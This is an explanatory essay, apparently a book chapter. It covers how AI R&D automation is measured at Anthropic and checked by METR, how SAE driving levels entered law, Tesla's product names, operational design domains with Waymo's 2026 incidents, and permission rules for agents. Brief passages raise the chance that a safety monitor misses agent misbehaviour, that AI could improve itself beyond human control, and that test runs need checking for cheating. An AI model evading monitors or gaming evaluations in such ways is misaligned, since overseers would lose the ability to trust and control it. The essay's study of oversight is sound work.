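Anthropic has published a set of levels together with a measurement of its own work. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that researchers and engineers do at leading AI companies, modelled on the US database of occupations, O*NET. The researchers split the work finely enough to rate jobs such as catching a problem during a training run, and they rated how far current AI automates each task:

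| Level | Role of AI | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | It is occasionally handy, for example for looking something up, but the work stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | It speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a human does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | It does large parts under close human direction, and a human makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
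| 4 | Leads | It completes most of the task from a general request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | It does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". Like the autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues, they rate a way of working rather than a model's general ability, so a model could lead every task at an AI company and still be poor at family law.

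Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Its researchers also warn that future AI might improve itself by methods unlike today's research, and a list of human tasks would then leave out what mattered.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced the R&D Automation Index. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

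Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves more than 64% at AL3.

Because so much work is rated AL3, the headline figure is sensitive to where the judge draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose a researcher asks Claude for an experiment, corrects its plan twice and rewrites part of the analysis. One judge might see close direction (AL3), and another might see supervision (AL4). A slightly more generous judge could add many percentage points without any change in how people work. Such differences in judgment are unlikely to explain the whole rise from under 1%, but they are a good reason to distrust the exact number.

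How the work is divided into categories could also affect the result. If each category has the same weight, splitting a heavily automated one into three raises the measured share of AI-led work. An outside appraiser would want to fix the categories and their weights in advance, for the same reason that an AGI test needs a fixed list of tasks.

Anthropic supplies the records, the model doing the work, the model rating it and the published result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Human specialists could check the ratings with fairly little work by rating a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks themselves, without seeing Claude's ratings. If the two sets of ratings matched on nearly all of those tasks, it would matter much less that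 the rating model was a copy of Claude.

It is hard to guess whether a biased developer would overstate or understate its figure. A high figure impresses investors, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026. But a high figure also alarms people who fear that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control, and it might bring stricter rules.

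In August, Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion decisions by the company's agents and blocked about one in 47,000. That rate may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. To tell which, an outsider would need to see some of the decisions that the monitor allowed.

### An outside evaluator inside the company

METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Unlike the index, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that acceleration is due to AI. METR estimated that the models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).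 METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

The assessment doesn't verify the 26%, but it fits the absence of any work at AL5. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress.

METR needed inside access to do this. An earlier Anthropic document had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's comparable figure, 1.9, was higher because it included models that the company had not released. METR also compared a public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, which readers of the public report alone could not have known.

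METR's expertise also helped it decide which evidence to discount. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Even a reviewer with much less access can catch mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took into account the corrections it expected from Anthropic and had no remaining complaint about how the company presented the evidence.

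In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic remove non-public information from what METR published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, which METR admits is more than would be ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies accelerate. The second reason is serious if acceleration is dangerous, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets, and readers can't tell how much of the missing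 text it covers.

METR measured a rate but did not declare that Anthropic had crossed any threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the view of Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member, that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She based this on reading the policy and her colleagues' report. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. An outsider could therefore measure the speed and offer an opinion, but Anthropic would still interpret its own threshold.

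### Independence, access and expertise

Anthropic has also committed to a more permanent arrangement, which McCandlish describes as separate from METR's assessment. It plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the automation index. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match the commitment.

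An evaluator who works inside a company for years will understand it better than a visitor would. They may also come to share its assumptions, or avoid findings that would upset people they see every day. The evaluating organisation could reduce this risk by rotating its staff between developers, though the developers might then worry about their secrets reaching competitors.

METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It is funded mainly by donations and does not accept payment from them, although The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that the major ones give it free computing credits. Anthropic invited METR and could decline to invite it again, and any developer that disliked a finding could do the same without giving a reason. An appraiser with the power to award AGI levels would need a contractual or legal right of access that the developer could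 not withdraw after a bad result, as GAO has with the Pentagon.

Secrecy is harder to solve, because the public can't inspect evidence that would help competitors. But two organisations could examine the same records separately and publish their conclusions before discussing them with each other. If both found that a system outperformed 90% of skilled adults on most tasks, outsiders would have more reason to believe it than if only one had, even without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's plan to admit several organisations would make this possible.

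An AGI appraiser would also have to control the test questions, know the exact model, harness and settings, and check the records of each run for cheating. If the test ran on the developer's computers, the developer could keep a copy of the questions, so the appraiser would need new ones for the next model. To award the Expert level on the Google DeepMind ladder, the appraiser would also have to find skilled people in many fields and compare their work with the system's. METR has about 30 staff, whereas a general assessment might require hundreds of translators, accountants, lawyers and programmers for a few days each. This would be expensive, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

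Even two honest appraisers with full access could award the same system different levels if each had to choose the tasks and the pass mark. The standard should therefore be set before anyone chooses an appraiser, preferably by people who don't yet know which systems would pass.

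## How the SAE driving levels entered the law

In California, a car's SAE level can decide whether its manufacturer needs a permit, even though nobody appraises the level. A company can sell a level 2 feature without a permit, but to sell a level 3 feature it must apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and show that it can cover $5 million in damages. Lawmakers and regulators, not SAE International, attached these duties to the levels, in stages, after the first edition of J3016 came out in 2014.

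### A voluntary standard

SAE International calls the use of J3016 "entirely voluntary" and says the document imposes no requirements. An engineer may conclude that a feature isn't level 4 because it sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback, but according to SAE International, it would be wrong to infer that the feature is unsafe or "non-compliant". A level 5 feature stays at level 5 even if it meets one road it can't handle. SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would verify a feature's level.

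But SAE International expected lawmakers to use the document. One of the document's stated purposes is to help answer which vehicles a law or regulation covers. Engineers supply the categories, and legislators decide what requirements apply to each one.

The SAE levels began as a shared vocabulary. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, interviewed one of the people behind J3016, who called it a convention that "could be other than it is" and added that critics couldn't argue about the standard without using its language. Labels such as "Level 2-Plus" exasperated the interviewee because J3016 has no intermediate levels. Such labels do little harm in an advertisement, but applying a legal duty that starts at level 3 requires deciding whether a feature has reached that level.

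The US Department of Transportation endorsed SAE's vocabulary for driving levels on September 20, 2016. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers were to use SAE's definitions to determine their vehicles' levels. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed. Because this was only guidance, manufacturers could legally ignore NHTSA's opinion.

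### California turns a level into a permit

California began regulating automated cars before J3016 existed. A 2012 statute defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human's active physical control or monitoring. In December 2016, Uber exposed a weakness in this wording. It began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving test cars without a permit, arguing that the cars were not autonomous because an employee had to monitor them. The DMV disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations.

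Contrary to Uber's argument, a feature designed for level 4 is at level 4 under J3016 even while a test driver supervises it. The DMV's rules for public use, which took effect in April 2018, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that meets SAE's definition of level 3, 4 or 5. Under that year's testing rules, a manufacturer that wanted to test without a driver had to certify that its vehicle met the description of level 4 or 5 (California DMV, 2018).

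The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) put the levels into the statute itself. It cites the April 2021 edition of J3016 "as may be revised". Read literally, those words let an SAE committee change who needs a permit in California by publishing a new edition, without a legislative vote. This helps the law keep up with engineering. But the DMV's latest testing rules cite the 2021 edition without the phrase "as may be revised", so a new edition could leave the statute and the testing rules with different definitions.

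The latest rules, which the DMV announced in April 2026, also give the DMV, rather than the manufacturer, the final say over the level. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle counts as autonomous if it can operate at level 3 or above, or if that is the goal of its design. The DMV may decide this from any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the news media. Having a monitor in the car does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle, which rules out Uber's argument. J3016 can let the manufacturer choose the level because nothing in J3016 depends on that choice. In California, a lower level makes things much easier for the manufacturer, so the state needed a way to check.

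### Two kinds of crash report

The federal government based a legal duty on the levels in June 2021, when NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with level 2 driver assistance or with automated driving systems, SAE's term for levels 3 to 5 (CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). A level 2 crash counts if the feature was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched itself off just before the crash.

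NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA kept the order's structure and eased some of the reporting requirements. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's commentary, notes earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order.

California's rules and the federal order now produce roughly these differences:

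| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 or 5, with no operator in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| California permit | None | For testing and for public use | For driverless testing and for public use |
| Other duties in California | None specific to automation | $5 million in insurance or equivalent; for public use, a recorder that saves sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision | The same, plus an emergency line that staff answer within 30 seconds and the ability to direct the fleet away from an area within two minutes |
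| Federal crash reports | Serious crashes | Serious crashes and many minor ones | Serious crashes and many minor ones |

Some duties in the right-hand column don't depend on the level. Since July 2026, California has required an emergency line when no human operator is physically present, so a level 4 car with an operator on board is exempt. This is sensible, because a firefighter who needs to move a stopped car cares whether someone is in it, not what its designers intended.

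NHTSA found that some companies had reported level 2 systems as automated driving systems and others had done the reverse. It is working with them to correct the data. Comparisons based on the uncorrected crash records therefore include some systems in the wrong group. Because the errors ran in both directions, carelessness or confusion is a more likely explanation than a general attempt to avoid reporting.

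The order rests on NHTSA's existing power to demand information about safety defects. Congress has long debated a statute on automated vehicles, but the latest attempt, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, was still a bill when California announced its new rules in April 2026. The bill would establish federal safety standards and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. NHTSA regulations already override California's statute where the two conflict, so new federal standards could displace parts of the state's permit system.

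### Germany's own definitions

The German parliament wrote its own definitions into the Road Traffic Act in 2017. The amendment used BASt's terms rather than SAE's, permitting "highly or fully automated" driving functions. Among other things, such a function must be able to control the vehicle, obey traffic law, let the driver override it at any time, and recognise when the driver needs to take over and give enough warning. The driver may turn their attention away from the road but must be ready to respond. Whoever switches the function on legally remains the driver, even while the car is steering.

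This wording did not work for a car with nobody in it, because nobody could take over. A second amendment in 2021 therefore allowed vehicles with an "autonomous driving function" to operate in approved areas without a driver. It created a new role, the technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. Germany's two amendments correspond roughly to SAE levels 3 and 4, but a German court can apply them without consulting J3016. But manufacturers have to learn a separate vocabulary for Germany, in which a "fully automated" car still needs a driver.

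### Tests for a car that stays in its lane

In 2020 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. The UN presented it as the first binding international regulation on level 3 automation. A manufacturer needs type approval to comply and can't just declare a level. For type approval, an authority must find that a type of vehicle meets the regulation before the manufacturer sells it. Other countries that apply the regulation then accept the approval.

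The first version covered speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The tests include staying in the lane, stopping for obstacles, following another vehicle and handing control back to the driver.

One requirement concerns a slower car that cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision when the other car enters the lane is greater than

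v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. The first term is what the car needs in order to shed that difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for delay. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 24 km/h. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, so the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds. At that speed difference, this is a gap of about 12 metres. If the gap is longer, and the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the system has to prevent the crash. If it is shorter, the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable.

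J3016 sets no performance threshold, so a level 3 feature that brakes too late is still level 3. Regulation 157 could set a precise threshold because it covers one function on one kind of road.

### The new global rules

On June 24, 2026, the same UN forum adopted much broader rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists one of them as Regulation 185, which provides for type approval of vehicles from cars to heavy trucks. A companion global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A new UN regulation usually takes effect at least six months after governments receive notice of it, so manufacturers are unlikely to obtain approvals under Regulation 185 before 2027.

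No single formula can cover every road, so the new rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also have a safety management system. The companion text calls for virtual, track and road tests, and for monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The safety case has to show that the system can safely perform "the entire Dynamic Driving Task". That phrase comes from J3016, which separates level 3 from level 2 by whether the system performs the entire task. The UN rules thus keep SAE's most important boundary, but manufacturers must now prove that a system has crossed it, whereas previously they could just declare it.

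*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a response from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology. That caution is reasonable, since approval authorities have not yet judged a safety case under the rules.

### Britain's replacement for the levels

The strongest case against putting the levels into law came from Britain. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed automated driving between 2018 and 2022 and recommended a legal threshold separate from the SAE levels. To decide whether to convict someone, a court needs to know whether that person was responsible for the driving and whether the car was safe enough to take over that responsibility. An SAE level indicates only who the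 manufacturer intended to be responsible, not whether the car was safe enough.

Parliament followed most of this advice in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

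The Act then names who is responsible:

- The *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives.
- The *user-in-charge* sits in the vehicle and can take over. While the feature is driving, this person is not guilty of offences such as speeding, but still has to deal with matters such as insurance and respond to a request to take over.
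- A *licensed operator* oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge.

Much of the Act depends on further regulations, and the government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the new test has had little practical use. The test is also closer to J3016 than the word "replacement" suggests, because neither treats a car as driving itself if a driver has to monitor it. The main difference is that under the Act a manufacturer's intentions are not enough for a car to qualify.

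### Tesla's names

The clearest dispute about labels concerned two Tesla product names that don't appear in J3016, "Autopilot" (sold since 2014) and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (sold since 2016). Tesla told California's DMV that both were level 2 features, which meant it needed no permit for them. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for a car with no driver, one whose user isn't driving, and one that performs any part of the driving. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word whether they have to watch the road.

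In filings that it dates to November 2023, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers. Among other statements, it cited Tesla's claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV, the cars could not do this when Tesla made the claim and still can't.

In its defence, Tesla invoked its right to free speech and argued that the DMV had implicitly approved the names by tolerating them for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla also pointed to its many warnings that drivers must supervise the car, and argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates.

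The last argument resembles the reasoning of J3016, since SAE levels also depend on what designers intend. But an engineer who assigns a level to a prototype is describing a product in development, whereas a customer's safety depends on what the car can already do when they buy it. Tesla's warnings are a better defence, though they show only that a careful reader could have found out the truth, not that the names gave the right impression.

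After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found Tesla's use of "Autopilot" misleading. The judge described "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity, as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on December 16, 2025 but reduced the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to act on "Autopilot".

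Tesla also avoided the sales suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla still sued on February 13, 2026 to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

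Customers have had less success. On October 16, 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The ruling was about whether customers could sue as a group, so it doesn't contradict the DMV's finding about the name.

Tesla stayed out of the permit system by classifying its feature at a low level, but gave the feature an ambitious name that helped to sell cars. J3016 could not prevent this, because a manufacturer can classify a feature correctly in a letter to a regulator and call it something else when marketing it. California needed separate rules on advertising. Britain's Act covers both classification and marketing, and makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it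 can drive itself.

### What triggers duties in AI law

Apart from the former contract terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI thresholds have had little legal effect. The main laws on advanced AI use other triggers:

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), general-purpose models | Over 10²⁵ operations of computing in training creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
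| EU AI Act (2024), high-risk systems | Use in a sensitive area, such as hiring or credit | Manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar thresholds for computing and revenue | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours |

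The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude guide to what it can do, but a developer can calculate it in advance. A common approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the EU threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. Nobody can make such a calculation for "Expert AGI", which requires a test that doesn't exist yet.

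This trigger is imperfect because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an older one above it. The EU Act partly allows for this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The criteria for designation include how well the model adapts to new tasks and its "level of autonomy". These are close to the generality and autonomy that Morris and colleagues rank, but the Act has no scale for either. A good AGI ladder could serve as evidence in these decisions without any duty starting automatically at a particular level.

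### A driver, a car and a boundary

Driving levels were useful to lawmakers mainly because traffic law had already assigned duties to drivers for about a century. At level 3, a machine takes over the central duty, watching the road, so legislators could see at once which rules no longer made sense. The laws described here use the boundary at level 3 and sometimes the one at level 4. Hardly any of them distinguish level 1 from level 2, or level 4 from level 5.

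The performance levels of Morris and colleagues have no such boundary, because no duty passes from one person to another when a system moves from the 50th to the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Autonomy levels are more promising. Suppose a pharmacy uses software that proposes doses, and a pharmacist approves each one. The pharmacist is what Feng, McDonald and Zhang call an approver, and still has a professional duty to catch mistakes. If the pharmacy lets the software dispense by itself, the pharmacist becomes an observer, and the law has to assign that duty. Britain's solution for cars, which is to make a named company responsible, could also work here. But this boundary exists only in occupations where the law already makes someone responsible for the decision, so it would not apply to planning holidays, where nobody has a comparable legal duty to check the itinerary.

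A car is a product that a state can identify, register and keep off the road. An AI model is partly comparable, since the EU and California already attach duties to individual models and their developers. But the same model can dispense medicine for a pharmacy and tutor a student on the same day. An authority that approved the model would know little about either use, and one that approved each use separately would have to review far more applications than a vehicle agency does.

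Legislators who cited an AGI ladder would also have to decide who may revise it. A committee with members from across the industry maintains J3016, whereas employees of Google DeepMind wrote the best-known AGI levels and have already renamed one. If a statute adopted those levels "as may be revised", employees of a regulated company could change the level at which its legal duties begin.

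## Stating where a capability claim holds: operational design domains

J3016 defines a feature's operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which it is specifically designed to work. These include the surroundings, the location, the time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. NHTSA used the same definition in an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

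A level is a poor guide to what a car can do unless the domain is also stated. A shuttle that drives itself along a few mapped streets is at level 4, and so is a car that can drive itself anywhere in the country except on snow. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, notes that only level 5 is unconditional. A developer could therefore extend a level 4 service from one district to nearly a whole continent without changing its level.

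### Describing the conditions

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a standard list of conditions, PAS 1883, in August 2020. Its technical author was Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. The list informed an international standard, ISO 34503, which is ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the international standard. Both documents sort conditions into the same groups:

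| Group | What it covers | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road types, lanes, junctions, signs, surfaces, tunnels, roadworks | At least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog, dust, light, data and positioning signals | Rain of up to 10 mm per hour |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, traffic density, emergency vehicles, the car's own speed | No faster than 40 km/h in rain |

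The limit of 10 mm per hour comes from a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicle could operate only in spaces shared with pedestrians and in winds of up to 15 metres per second. Its domain included cracked surfaces but excluded potholes.

Broad terms are risky for developers because ISO's rules commit a developer who names a category to everything in it. "Rain" includes a cloudburst of more than 100 mm per hour, so the developer of a car that can handle only light rain has to state a limit, such as 2.5 mm per hour. Similarly, a developer who names a district promises that the car can handle everything inside it except what the developer explicitly excludes. The Navy's assessors had no such rule for the Columbia-class submarine.

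Conditions can also depend on each other. Khastgir points out that a written statement can express a rule such as "motorways, but not in rain", which a simple checklist can't.

### Detecting the boundary

A car must be able to detect when it is about to leave its design domain. ISO therefore separates the design domain from the target operational domain, where someone wants to use the car, and the current operational domain, the conditions around the car at this moment. The car or a dispatcher compares current conditions with the design domain and should detect an upcoming exit early enough to act. Developers have to define each limit so that this is possible, for example by setting the boundary at two minutes of heavy rain.

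At the boundary of its domain, the car can switch to a reduced mode, such as a lower speed. A level 3 car can prompt its user to take over. Otherwise the car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. ISO recommends testing inside the domain, across the boundary and outside it, where the system should not switch on.

ISO acknowledges that no practical definition will cover everything that can happen where a car is used. Designers need a fallback for conditions nobody thought to list as well as those they excluded.

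### Waymo's changing domain

In October 2026 Waymo served 24 square miles of Las Vegas and announced nearly 250 more square miles across five other areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville. It offered freeway rides in five of its markets. It had launched in Denver in September, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), it was still testing its cars in snow.

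Several of Waymo's problems that year occurred at the edges of its domain:

| Date in 2026 | Condition | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Closed freeway ramps in Phoenix | Drove past the closure signs, six times in all |
| April 20 | A flooded road with a 40 mph limit | One car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and went on |
| November 5 and 9 | Closed freeway lanes | Drove into the closed sections, three cars each day |
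| November 18 | Flooded streets in San Francisco | Stopped, in some cases blocking other traffic |

The April entries come from two NHTSA filings, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the boundary, while the car on the flooded road detected the hazard but responded badly. Better sensors might have helped in Phoenix but would have done little on the flooded road.

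The San Francisco cars stopped, which is roughly what a car should do at its limit. But Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers had to go around it. One well-known problem with SAE's levels, according to Fernández Llorca, is the question of what counts as an acceptable minimal risk condition.

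Waymo had tried to solve the freeway problem by changing its domain. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), it stopped using freeways in May and returned in July. Eleven of its cars then entered closed lanes from October 1 onward. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three of these cases came three days after Waymo had narrowed its domain to avoid freeway closures. California's DMV barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo said nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and that it was still working on a remedy on November 20.

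Excluding closed lanes from a car's operational design domain is useless if the car can't detect them, but excluding all freeways works because a route planner can enforce the rule from a map. Waymo similarly paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, ahead of forecast storms, so that individual cars would not have to estimate the water's depth.

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles, up to June 2026. Even if the company's own analysis is exactly right, it is compatible with the trouble on freeways, because cars can do well on average across a domain and still handle a rare condition badly. The figure comes from five metropolitan areas that do not include Denver, so it provides little evidence about driving in snow.

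Waymo's cars could carry passengers on freeways on November 10 but not two days later, though they were at level 4 on both days.

### One code for domain, level and readiness

Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, propose a short code that would show such a change. They considered ISO's full description too detailed for comparing products, so they reduced it to five categories plus a space for other restrictions. The code starts with the SAE level and ends with an automated driving readiness level (ADRL), adapted from NASA's scale. At ADRL 3 and 4, engineers test in simulations. At ADRL 7, they validate a real vehicle in its domain with a safety driver, and at ADRL 9, the system is in commercial use without a safety driver.

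Their code for Waymo's service in San Francisco was:

| Part | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 4 | High automation |
| Country | US | United States |
| Road users | ★ | All kinds, including pedestrians and cyclists |
| Road types | H+U | Highways and city streets |
| Environment | NR | Day and night, dry or wet, but no ice, snow or fog |
| Speed | v3 | Below 60 km/h |
| Other restrictions | onlySF | San Francisco only |
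| Readiness | ADRL9 | In commercial use without a safety driver |

By comparison, they also rate Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot at ADRL 9, but only on dry highways in daylight with another vehicle ahead.

An advantage of the format is that readers can spot errors, such as those in the Waymo code. The code includes highways, but Waymo did not begin running robotaxis on California's freeways until November 2025, and the code's limit of 60 km/h is low for a highway. Betz and colleagues acknowledge that experts might classify the same system differently.

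Under their definitions, Waymo would have needed two codes in late November 2026. Its city service was still at ADRL 9, but its freeway driving was at ADRL 7 at best, because the company was continuing it only with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Betz and colleagues also argue that a level 4 car on a highway must handle more than the main road, since it may have to take a sleeping passenger to a safe parking place. Their code for this wider domain, H+, includes construction sites, so a developer could not honestly use it for a car that drives into closed lanes. But ADRL 9, the top readiness level, requires only approval and commercial use, so a service can hold it before anyone discovers such a fault.

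### Intended uses and permissions in AI

AI developers already publish partial equivalents of a domain statement. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. A card lists the intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, and factors that may affect performance, such as lighting or camera type. These factors are similar to ISO's environmental conditions. However, a card for a general-purpose model may list "commercial and research use" as an intended use, which is about as broad as defining a car's domain as "roads".

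Large developers also publish system cards, which report tests of a model's abilities and risks. These contain far more evidence, but a customer has to work out whether any of the tests resemble their own use.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further. Its guidance on machine learning, updated in 2024, distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of its machine-learning part. Developers have to define the ranges of the inputs, show that their data cover them, and monitor whether inputs stay within them during use. For example, the ODD of a program that finds runways in camera images might specify the altitude, angle of approach and visibility, and a separate check could warn the pilot when an image falls outside those ranges. Defining and monitoring these ranges is practical because the program performs only one task.

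For agents, the nearest equivalent of an operational design domain is a set of permissions. *Sapien* (2026) discusses general-purpose assistants, whose tools either gather information, such as by reading an email, or change something, such as by making a bank transfer. It proposes a stateful policy engine, a program that checks an agent's actions against rules and can take earlier actions into account. For example, the rules might allow an agent to send emails until it has opened a confidential file.

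*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends symbolic guardrails, rules that ordinary code enforces, for agents that work in a single domain. It classifies coding agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. This is sensible, since an agent that can run any command can do almost anything a person can do at a keyboard, even if "coding" sounds like a narrow job.

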